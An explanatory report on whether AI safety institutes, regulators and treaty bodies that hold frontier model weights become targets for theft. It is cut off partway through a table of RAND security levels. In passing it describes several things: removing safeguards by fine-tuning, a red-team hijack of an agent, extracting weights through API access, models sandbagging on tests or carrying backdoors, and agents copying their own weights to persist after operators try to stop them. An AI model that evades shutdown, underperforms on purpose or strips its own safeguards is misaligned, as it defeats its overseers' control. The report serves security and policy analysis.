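# AI safety institutes and international bodies as targets for model weight theft

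## What are model weights, and why would a verifier's copy be worth stealing?

Model weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts until an AI model produces useful outputs. Anyone who has a trained model's weights and suitable hardware can run the model or alter it. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their most capable models private and sell access over the internet. Governments have begun to test such models before release, and some proposals go further and would have a national or international body hold many developers' weights in confidence, to check what the models can do or whether the developers are keeping to an agreement. Criminals, competitors and foreign intelligence services would all have reason to steal that body's copies.

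A verifier is any outside body that examines a developer's model, such as a national testing institute, a regulator or a treaty agency. The national testing institutes include the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. A regulator can instead rely on law. The EU's AI Act requires providers of models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them, and an accompanying Code of Practice commits its signatories to giving independent evaluators sufficient access. A treaty agency would be a body that several states set up to check compliance with an agreement on AI. None exists,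 and *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of the US government's readiness for AI threats, cites only early writing on such institutions.

Giving a verifier its own copy of the weights always adds some risk of theft, because a thief can then also reach them through the verifier's staff, buildings and networks. The amount of added risk depends on how well the verifier guards the copy. Whether the verifier holds a copy at all depends on how it tests the model.

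### What a thief would gain

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval regulation of frontier AI, describes a trained model as essentially a single computer file. Developers of closed models rarely publish the size of that file, but open models allow a rough estimate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released for download in August 2025, has about 120 billion weights, as its name indicates. At two bytes per weight, a common storage format, the file would be 240 gigabytes. Compressed to half a byte per weight, it would be 60 gigabytes. A model with ten times as many weights would take up 2.4 terabytes at two bytes each. A reasonable guess for a frontier model is therefore hundreds of gigabytes to a few terabytes, though this range is calculated from assumed weight counts rather than disclosed by developers. A 2.4-terabyte file fits on a portable drive and takes a little over five hours to copy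 over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. *AI Emergency Preparedness* quotes researchers at RAND, the US research institute that also devised a five-step security scale for weights, who single out the weights because they combine the results of all the computing power, data processing and algorithmic work that went into training. The researchers add that in some cases a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. *Certified Safe* somewhat overstates the value of the weights when it treats possessing them as functionally equivalent to having trained the model, because a thief who has only the file still needs hardware to run it and does not learn how to train its successor. Hurel and colleagues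 accordingly list model theft separately from "capability reconstruction", in which an adversary learns enough about a developer's training methods and data to build a similar model.

A company can change stolen passwords, but a developer has no comparable remedy for stolen weights, because the controls it relies on work through its own servers. With a hosted model, the developer can update the filters, watch for misuse, cut off an abusive customer or shut the system down. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the loss of those powers among the distinctive properties of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights on purpose. The developer also loses those powers over a stolen copy, which runs on the thief's machines without the developer's knowledge.

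A thief can also escape a model's safeguards. Some safeguards, such as classifiers that screen the model's inputs and outputs, are separate from the weights, so the thief leaves them behind. Others, such as a trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests, are in the weights, but the thief can remove them by fine-tuning, or training the model further on new examples. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which retraining on harmful examples disabled the safeguards of open models, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a thief could then redistribute the unrestricted version at scale. Developers are working on models that resist such tampering, and the most promising method is to filter harmful material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this can prevent hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after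 training, though it may also remove useful abilities. A developer that expects to keep its weights private has less reason to accept that loss, so a stolen closed model might be easier to misuse than one whose developer prepared it for publication.

No one can recall the copies, either. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but anyone who saved the file can post it again. An intelligence service that stole weights for its own use would presumably not post them, so there would be nothing to take down.

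A thief's advantage fades as open-weight models catch up. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that leading closed models were less than a year ahead of leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that OpenAI found gpt-oss-120b only 1.2 percentage points behind its frontier closed model on a biological test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. If anyone can download a comparable model a year later, the thief has gained a year's lead. That may still matter a great deal to a rival state or a competitor, and the lead in one dangerous skill can be much longer than the average across many benchmarks.

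A verifier's copy could be worth more to a thief than the product on sale. A model in pre-release testing is newer than anything on the market. Testers also often ask for a safeguards-removed model, with refusals and filters reduced or removed, because they learn little about what a model can do when it refuses. A thief who stole that version could skip retraining the model to remove its safeguards.

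### Access and custody

Testers distinguish degrees of access by how much of a model they can see. With black-box access, a tester sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigned to each word it might have produced. White-box access gives a full view of the internals, including activations (the values the network computes while processing an input) and gradients (which show how changing each weight would affect the result). *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) combines these degrees with the information and time a tester receives to define three access levels.

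| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including the model's written reasoning, versions saved during training and a safeguards-removed variant | Minimal: system prompt, topics in the training data, list of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Grey-box: adds output probabilities and fine-tuning on the tester's own data | Substantial: adds detailed evaluation methods and settings | At least 20 business days |
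| AL3 | White-box: adds activations, gradients, freely designed fine-tuning and direct access to classifiers | Comprehensive: adds a breakdown of the training data and full internal reports | More than 20 business days |

AL1 already includes the variant with safeguards removed, so a tester can work with the most dangerous version of a model without seeing its internals.

A verifier has custody of a model, in the sense that matters for theft, when it holds a working copy of the weights on systems it controls. None of these levels of access determines who has custody. A developer can bring testers to its own premises or offer them white-box tools through an API, a programming interface that receives their requests. Charnock and colleagues note that with API access the parameters never leave the developer's servers. A verifier could also hold a complete copy in its own data centre and only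 send it questions, which would be black-box testing with the full exposure to theft. Public accounts of government testing often don't make clear whether a tester received weights or remote access, and a phrase such as "deep access" could mean either.

An accident at Elon Musk's company xAI illustrates the difference. An employee left a private access key publicly visible on the code-sharing site GitHub, and for two months anyone who found it could have queried at least 60 private or fine-tuned models, some of them unreleased, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025). The security firm GitGuardian had warned the employee on 2 March 2025, but the key still worked on 30 April. The key only let people query the models, and xAI could end that access by cancelling it. Cancelling a key would not have stopped anyone from using copies of the weights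 if the employee had posted those instead.

The deepest levels of access are harder to distinguish from custody. Hurel and colleagues adopt the AL1 to AL3 scale but describe AL3 more broadly, to include reading and even rewriting the weights. A tester who can read every weight over a remote link can also copy every weight, and so effectively has custody unless the developer limits what leaves its systems. Even narrower access can leak information. Charnock and colleagues warn that output probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and that activations and gradients might allow a tester to recover internal parameters or weights. In the clearest example that Hurel and colleagues cite, from 2024, researchers extracted part of a commercial language model in this way. Part of a model is far less useful to a thief than a working copy, so remote access still removes most of the danger,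 provided the developer restricts and monitors what testers can extract.

Testers have good reasons to want more than black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Casper and colleagues, is the standard statement of the case. As Hurel and colleagues summarise it, black-box testers can try only a limited number of inputs, their choice of inputs biases the result, and they may misread what caused an output because they don't know the model's design. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. Later work has added evidence from attacks that manipulate a model's internal state or fine-tune it. In Charnock and colleagues' review, these attacks uncovered harmful capabilities that questioning had missed entirely. Some of this research also uses activations to detect sandbagging,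 where a model underperforms on a test of its abilities. Detecting it has become more pressing because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, according to Bengio and colleagues. The case is weakened by the fact that researchers obtained this evidence mostly on open models. Charnock and colleagues concede that, as of January 2026, no external evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed one. They consider AL2 clearly within reach for developers and describe AL3 as experimental. The argument concerns what a tester can see and change, so it supports custody of the weights only if developers cannot provide the same tools on their own machines.

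### The public record of weight theft

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Weights have leaked, however, most famously when Meta's LLaMA model appeared on a file-sharing network in 2023 after Meta had sent it to approved researchers. The absence of confirmed thefts is weak evidence of safety, because a state that had copied a model would keep quiet about it and the developer might never notice. Hurel and colleagues also observe that companies still disclose little about security incidents involving frontier models. Bengio and colleagues cite research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

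How much a verifier's copy adds to the risk also depends on what counts as theft. Hurel and colleagues include distillation, in which someone queries a model at great scale and trains an imitation on the answers. They cite OpenAI's 2025 statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this to OpenAI's models. An imitator never obtains the original weights and can work through an ordinary customer account, so a verifier's copy would make little difference to that threat. Hurel and colleagues also mention a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with stealing trade secrets about the hardware and software of Google's training data centres. That information is valuable, but the alleged theft didn't include a model.

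Companies that store other people's models are in a position closer to a verifier's. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) describes how researchers from the security firm Wiz spent a year trying to break into three of them, Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, and succeeded each time. They uploaded malicious models, broke out of the software containers meant to keep customers separate, and reached customers' private models and datasets. These attacks were demonstrations, and the companies fixed the flaws. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system carried out a real intrusion at Hugging Face from start to finish. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models.

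An incident at Fireworks AI, a US company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers, is the closest to a confirmed case. On 6 October 2026 the company discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials, but at first it detected no unauthorised access to customers' models. On 24 October attackers exploited a breach at an outside cloud provider to enter its development machines. According to the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), the company acknowledged in November that intruders had accessed some customers' confidential data, datasets and incomplete model weights. Accounts differ on which intrusion exposed the models. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026) links the exposure to the earlier intrusion, while the Russian business outlet Инк links it to the later one.

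It is debatable whether this amounts to weight theft, because the weights were incomplete and none of these reports establishes that the intruders left with a model they could run. Fireworks mainly serves open models, according to Инк, so some of the exposed files may have been customers' adaptations of weights that anyone can download. No report mentions a frontier developer's closed model. 林 links the attack to criminals who resell stolen access to language models, which suggests that the attackers wanted computing power and came across the weights while getting it. Still, the customers had entrusted their models to Fireworks, and in the October 24 intrusion the attackers got in through a supplier one step further removed from those customers.

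## What do government testers hold today?

Few developers or testing institutes say whether testers receive a copy of the weights, but the details they publish about CAISI and AISI are mostly consistent with remote access to models that stay on the developers' servers. Government computers hold some closed models, but in the best-documented case scientists use the model for research and no testing institute is in charge. The public position of the main bodies as of December 2026 is as follows.

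| Body | Weights of closed models | Where testing happens | For how long | Who else can take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Unknown; published details fit remote access | Mostly unstated; agreements allow classified environments | Before and after release; no published limit | Evaluators from across government |
| Agencies acting under Executive Order 14409 (US) | Unknown; the order refers only to "access" | Unstated; the benchmarking is classified | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | NSA, Treasury, CISA, NIST and others |
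| AISI (UK) | Unknown; published details fit remote access | Staff work in London; location of the models mostly unstated | From a limited period before release to several months | CAISI; AISI also shares findings with British security agencies |
| AI Office (EU) | Can request access by API or "further" technical means | Unstated | Set in each request | Independent experts whom the Commission appoints |

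### CAISI

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency of the US Commerce Department. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two voluntary agreements giving CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, access to new models before and after public release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). In May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five developers, and disclosed that it had renegotiated the earlier agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on models not yet released.

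The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the early agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing. Any terms on where CAISI may store a model, or when it must delete one, are therefore probably confidential.

NIST said in its May announcement that developers "frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards". "Provide" could mean handing over files, but developers also use the word for models they host. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company "provided" models ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, and describes the overall arrangement as access to its systems at various stages of development. Testers used the unprotected versions to develop attacks, which they then refined against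 increasingly strong defences. They also used "helpful-only" models, which developers train to follow instructions without refusing, to measure dangerous abilities and to score how harmful an answer was. A tester can do all of this over a remote connection.

Other details in Anthropic's account suggest that the models stayed with the company. CAISI and AISI tested several successive versions of Anthropic's classifiers and saw the scores they assigned to inputs and outputs. Anthropic can show testers such scores from its own servers. If it had shipped the whole system to each institute, it would have had to send a new package every time it changed a classifier.

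A file of model weights would have been of little use to CAISI in its July 2025 work with OpenAI, because its testers were examining a running online service. CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer OpenAI runs for it, and later attacked the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new security flaws and combined them with a method of hijacking the agent. The combined attack succeeded about half the time and could have let an intruder control the computer systems the agent could access in that session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

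This does not rule out institutes holding weights in other cases, since an institute can also run black-box tests on its own copy of a model. CAISI also has experience with models that anyone can download. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. A thief gains nothing by stealing that model from CAISI, but a centre that assesses such models may already have some of the equipment it would need to run a closed one.

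The strongest hint that government testers hold model weights is the May announcement's statement that the agreements support testing in classified environments. Classified networks are normally cut off from the public internet, so a tester inside one cannot connect directly to a developer's commercial API. Someone has to install the model on the classified network or build a special link to it. Even if the model is installed, a cloud company that runs classified data centres for the government might hold the copy, leaving the testing institute with only remote access. The agreements allow such testing, but the announcement does not show how often it has happened. According to its own page, CAISI leads "unclassified evaluations", which suggests that another agency leads classified testing.

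Several agencies could do so. NIST says that evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's tests and that they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI convenes. When the government set up the taskforce in November 2024, its members came from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and from the National Institutes of Health. CAISI also coordinates with the intelligence agencies. In October 2026 it worked with two other agencies to issue guidance on incidents involving AI agents. They were the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified US networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the guidance singles out copying model weights as a way for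 a misbehaving agent to persist after its operators try to stop it. An evaluator that held the weights on the same network as the agent under test would have to guard against the agent as well as outside thieves.

Other agencies can participate without each receiving a model. An Energy Department evaluator might write questions about nuclear materials for CAISI staff to run, sit in on a session, or log in separately, but NIST does not specify which. If CAISI had custody of a model, every additional agency with direct access to the machines would add potential insider threats.

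Outsiders also have less information than they did a year ago. CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, and two former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In November 2026 the centre did request comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), but guidance on how to run evaluations in general does not replace reports on the particular models CAISI has tested.

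### Executive Order 14409

President Trump opened a second route for government testing on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409. The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the leading role to the security agencies and concentrates on what models can do in cyberattacks. It works in three steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, consulting NIST and others, develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
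2. A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the government may see a model well before the public does. Breaking Defense (2026) instead describes a window of 30 days before publication in which both agencies and selected companies have access. Tom's Hardware reported that a White House draft in May had allowed 90 days. A shorter window gives a thief less time if the government holds a copy and deletes it afterwards, but the order doesn't mention deletion.

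The order doesn't mention weights, copies or transfers of files either. It refers to "access", which a developer could provide through a login to its own servers, a supervised visit or a disk. The text therefore doesn't establish that the government receives a copy of each model. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) also writes only of "early access".

The order makes access subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". These protections would make sense whether officials held the weights or had only a remote login, because an official with only a login could still leak answers from a model with its safeguards removed, a description of the model's defences, or the login itself. The order does not specify who decides what is "appropriate" or set a particular security standard.

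The answers may be in the voluntary framework that the order told the agencies to design within 60 days. The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that the framework was final, but did not release the document or say when companies would start using it (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Semafor reported that the White House had discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic and had no plan to release the details. Semafor's columnist defended some of the secrecy, arguing that early knowledge of a model's offensive abilities could be strategically valuable to the United States. That argument is stronger for keeping test results and benchmarks secret than for concealing whether the agencies hold weights, because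 a general statement on custody would reveal little about what any model can do.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside body to catch mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already work for the agencies and have secure facilities. An independent assessor might well improve the judgements, but another organisation would then have access to the models. If the assessor needed copies, they could be stolen from there too.

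Even if the government receives no weights, the order will add to what it knows about models. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems creates a possible target. It expects participating companies to face more probing questions about their models' architecture and training data. A thief could not run a model with this information, but a rival might find it useful for building a similar one.

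Anthropic has separately promised designated government partners expanded early access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the Reuters report by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman. In June 2026 the Commerce Department had used export controls to bar the company from distributing the models to any foreign national, and Anthropic made the promise after the government lifted the restrictions. The partners will test models and safeguards before deployment with support from Anthropic's technical staff, according to GovConWire. The staff could be helping officials use a hosted model or keeping a local copy running, so it is unclear from the promise who will hold the weights.

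### AISI

AISI has more staff than most of its counterparts and has described its work in more detail. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that about 100 employees from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies work in a government building on Parliament Square in London. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. AISI has no regulatory power, so it can test only what developers agree to show it. It shares some unpublished research with certain government agencies and companies, but this does not mean it shares models with them.

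The most detailed public description of AISI's access comes from OpenAI. Beginning in May 2025, AISI tried to defeat the safeguards that stop OpenAI's models from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger. The two teams met about once a week until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. AISI would find a weakness, OpenAI would strengthen the system, and AISI would attack it again. The process produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

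OpenAI also switched off the system that bans abusive accounts, so that AISI could keep attacking without being locked out. If AISI had been running the weights on its own computers, OpenAI would have had no account to ban. OpenAI also built custom configurations in response to AISI's results, which it could do quickly on its own servers. This is good evidence that the programme used remote access, though OpenAI never says so outright. The evidence covers only one programme at one company, and OpenAI may have supplied models differently for other tests.

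The AI Security Institute's own descriptions are less clear about whether it holds model weights. In September 2025 it said Anthropic and OpenAI had given it "in-depth model access", including non-public tools and details of safeguards. The New York Times also reports that the institute's researchers are not told how leading models are trained. AL3, the deepest level of white-box access, therefore seems unlikely, since it includes a breakdown of the training data. But a developer could supply the weights and still keep its training methods secret.

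The length of access has varied. In 2024, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet during "a limited period of pre-deployment access", according to their report, as reproduced by Longterm Wiki. In April 2026, Anthropic gave AISI access to Mythos, a model it had withheld from the public because it was good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The New York Times reported that AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

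That access depends on the goodwill of American companies and, increasingly, on American policy. Anthropic didn't give AISI access to Mythos 5.1, a later model in the series, before its release in September 2026, but let similar US organisations test it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which draws on Financial Times reporting, describes this as the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic gave no public reason. British officials saw signs of a wider protectionist turn among US technology companies, while a government spokesperson pointed out that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. A company that hesitates to let a foreign institute query its most dangerous model seems unlikely to send that institute the weights.

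In April 2024, the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and to "share model access", according to the AI Security Institute. They could share remote access through a second set of logins, which the developer could refuse or cancel. If one institute held the weights, it might instead give the other a copy, and the weights' security would then depend on both institutes. The published summary of the agreement doesn't specify either method. CAISI and AISI have continued to work together, as NIST (2025) confirmed when it described their tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems.

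The AI Security Institute (AISI) has begun to publish on its own security. On 1 October 2026 it posted *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, which it describes as an update on recent security changes to its frontier evaluations "and the work that remains". Whether any government institute could meet the standard expected of a frontier developer depends on that standard and on the kind of access the institute has.

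### The EU AI Office

Unlike CAISI and AISI, the European Commission's AI Office can compel a developer to cooperate. Article 92 of the AI Act allows it to evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the provider is complying with the Act, if the documents it has already requested are insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks across the EU, in particular after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's powers to enforce these rules began to apply on 2 August 2026.

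The article is more specific than the American order about the means of access. The Commission may request access to a model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Access through an API leaves the weights with the provider. Source code, the instructions for building and running a model, is usually separate from the weights. The article doesn't name the weights, but "further appropriate technical means" could cover an inspection on the provider's premises, white-box tools or, on a broad reading, a copy. A provider could resist a request for its weights by arguing that a copy is not "appropriate" when the Commission could answer the same question with a remote tool.

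Each request must give its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and set a period for providing access. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards, which might make deeper access unnecessary.

The Commission can also appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel, to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. If these experts received copies of the weights, the weights could spread to universities or private firms in several countries. Article 92 leaves the detailed arrangements for evaluations, including how experts are involved, to implementing acts that the Commission must adopt. Those rules will affect the risk of theft more than the article's wording, because they can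 determine whether an expert works through a remote connection or receives a copy of the model.

The Act gives confidential material some protection wherever it ends up. Under Article 78, the authorities that apply the Act must request only strictly necessary data, protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it. The text of Executive Order 14409 has no equivalent duty to delete. However, "adequate" remains undefined, and deleting the weights helps only if nobody has already copied them.

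### Models that governments use

Governments are also customers of AI companies, and some of the clearest evidence that they hold model weights comes from these deals. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to deploy one of its o-series reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Scientists at Los Alamos and two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, were to share the system for research. A supercomputer can run a model only if the weights are loaded onto it, so this arrangement put a closed model's weights on a US government machine.

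Los Alamos received the model for scientific research, not as a verifier, and OpenAI chose the model and the terms. Still, the case shows that a leading developer will let its weights leave its own data centres for a government site it considers secure enough. It is weaker evidence about whether the same developer would send an unreleased model with its safeguards removed to a civilian testing institute, because the model would usually be more dangerous and the site less heavily guarded.

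Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the US nuclear arsenal, comes closer to giving a government tester custody of a model. In 2024 the NNSA tested a version of Claude in a top-secret environment to learn whether it would reveal dangerous nuclear information. The testers' questions were also sensitive, which is a good reason to bring a model into a classified system instead of sending the questions to a company. Anthropic has not made clear who controlled the computers that held the model, so it is uncertain whether the NNSA had custody. Anthropic presents its collaboration with the NNSA and the department's laboratories as a pattern for other areas of national security. If other agencies tested models the same way, more copies would end up on classified networks.

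Commercial clouds make such cases harder to classify. In 2024 Microsoft installed OpenAI's GPT-4 in a cloud cut off from the internet for US intelligence agencies. The agencies could use the model without depending on OpenAI's public service, but Microsoft operated the cloud. Such an agency is closer to a customer with a private connection than to a body with its own copy, although the weights are now in one more place that a thief could target.

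The NSA's use of Mythos is a recent example of the same uncertainty. Anthropic initially offered the model to about 40 companies and organisations, including at least two in the federal government, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). When the export controls arrived in June, Anthropic disabled all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). The NSA was using the latest Mythos build and was among those affected, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). This suggests that the agency used Mythos through servers where Anthropic could cut off its access. But the NSA might have held a copy and stopped using it to comply with the order, so the episode is only modest evidence that it had no copy.

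Nextgov also describes Mythos 5 as a version with some cybersecurity safeguards removed, which Anthropic supplies to vetted groups for defensive work, so testers are not the only outsiders with access to less restricted models. The number of government users is also likely to grow. According to the Congressional Research Service, three days after Executive Order 14409 Trump issued a memorandum directing the national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. Some of that use will be on classified networks. A copy is equally useful to a thief whether the government holds it for testing or for use, so a government that limits its testers to remote access could still expose the same model through its other departments.

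### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

A bill in Congress would let the US government demand model weights from developers. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers of the most advanced systems to take part. On request, they would have to give the department the materials it needs, which could include a system's code, training data, weights and architecture details. A developer that deployed a system without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

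The bill names weights among the things the Energy Department may ask for, whereas the executive order and Article 92 of the AI Act do not. A developer could not easily meet a duty to "provide" weights by giving the department a login to its servers, so a request would probably leave the government holding a copy. The department would not have to ask for weights, however, and could decide that remote testing was enough. It oversees Los Alamos and the other nuclear weapons laboratories, so it has more experience of guarding secrets and running large computers than a new testing agency would have.

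The bill has not passed, so it gives the department no powers yet. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed mandatory testing before release as something Congress might consider. If the bill does not pass before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and the senators would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will have majorities in both chambers following the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats seem eager to use those majorities but that it is unclear what form their AI legislation will take. One candidate is the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsor is reworking to add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help to build their successors.

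Private auditors may get deep access sooner than any new public agency. Leading AI companies have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). OpenAI has already signed agreements with four private evaluators, who will get access to some of its internal models and source code at OpenAI's laboratories, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

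## What security is expected of frontier developers, and do they provide it?

A verifier that promises to guard model weights as well as their developer does needs a way to measure the developer's security. The usual measure is a five-level scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, May 2024). RAND meant it as a guide for companies' security teams and described it as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Others have since adopted its vocabulary. The EU's Code of Practice refers to the study, and an industry group is drafting a full standard for the scale's highest level.

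### How RAND built the scale

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They combined the interviews with published evidence to work out who might try to steal weights, how they could do it, which attacks each attacker could carry out, and what would stop them.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts attackers' operations into five classes of operational capacity, from those of amateurs (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). One intelligence service can therefore appear in more than one class. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year but reserve OC5 for a handful of targets. The threat to a particular set of weights therefore depends as much on how badly a state wants them as on how skilled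 its hackers are.

OC3, the most mixed class, covers both large criminal groups and insiders, who have far less money and expertise but may already have access to the weights. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

The researchers then listed 38 ways to get at weights, which they call attack vectors, in nine categories. Four categories cover familiar computer intrusions: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five cover attacks specific to AI, unusual routes into data or networks (such as wiretaps), physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired. RAND included an attack if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most of the experts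 who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public. Some attacks are cheap. Anyone can buy a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of the computer it is plugged into.

One of the 38 attack vectors applies directly to verifiers. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" as a way of bypassing a security system, and warns that a thief can use such a copy even when the main system is well defended. A verifier's copy would fit that description if the verifier had weaker security than the developer. RAND also designed its security scale to cover models that a separate organisation runs on its own premises, so the scale needs little adaptation for a verifier that holds the weights.

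Experts rated how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They assumed a single attempt by the most capable attacker in the class against an average technology company with only widely available security. An attacker who keeps trying has better odds than the score implies. The researchers combined the ratings by judging where expert opinion centred, rather than by calculating an average, and discarded claims that known attacks contradicted. They then generally assigned each defensive measure to the lowest security level whose corresponding attackers scored above 1 on the attack it counters, and adjusted the results in further rounds with the experts.

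Eight attacks scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5. A company that has planned only for criminals may have no defence against these. The ratings for states are also the least certain. The experts agreed much less about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower classes, and many of those who worked in national security told RAND that the vast majority of the most heavily resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

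### The five levels

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up RAND study on protecting training techniques, reprints the definitions of the attackers and security levels. The table combines these definitions with examples of the measures in the 2024 study. Each level also includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Upper limit of the operation | Examples of measures |
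|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login; access logs; encryption where practical |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers; monitoring of every copy; outside security reviews |
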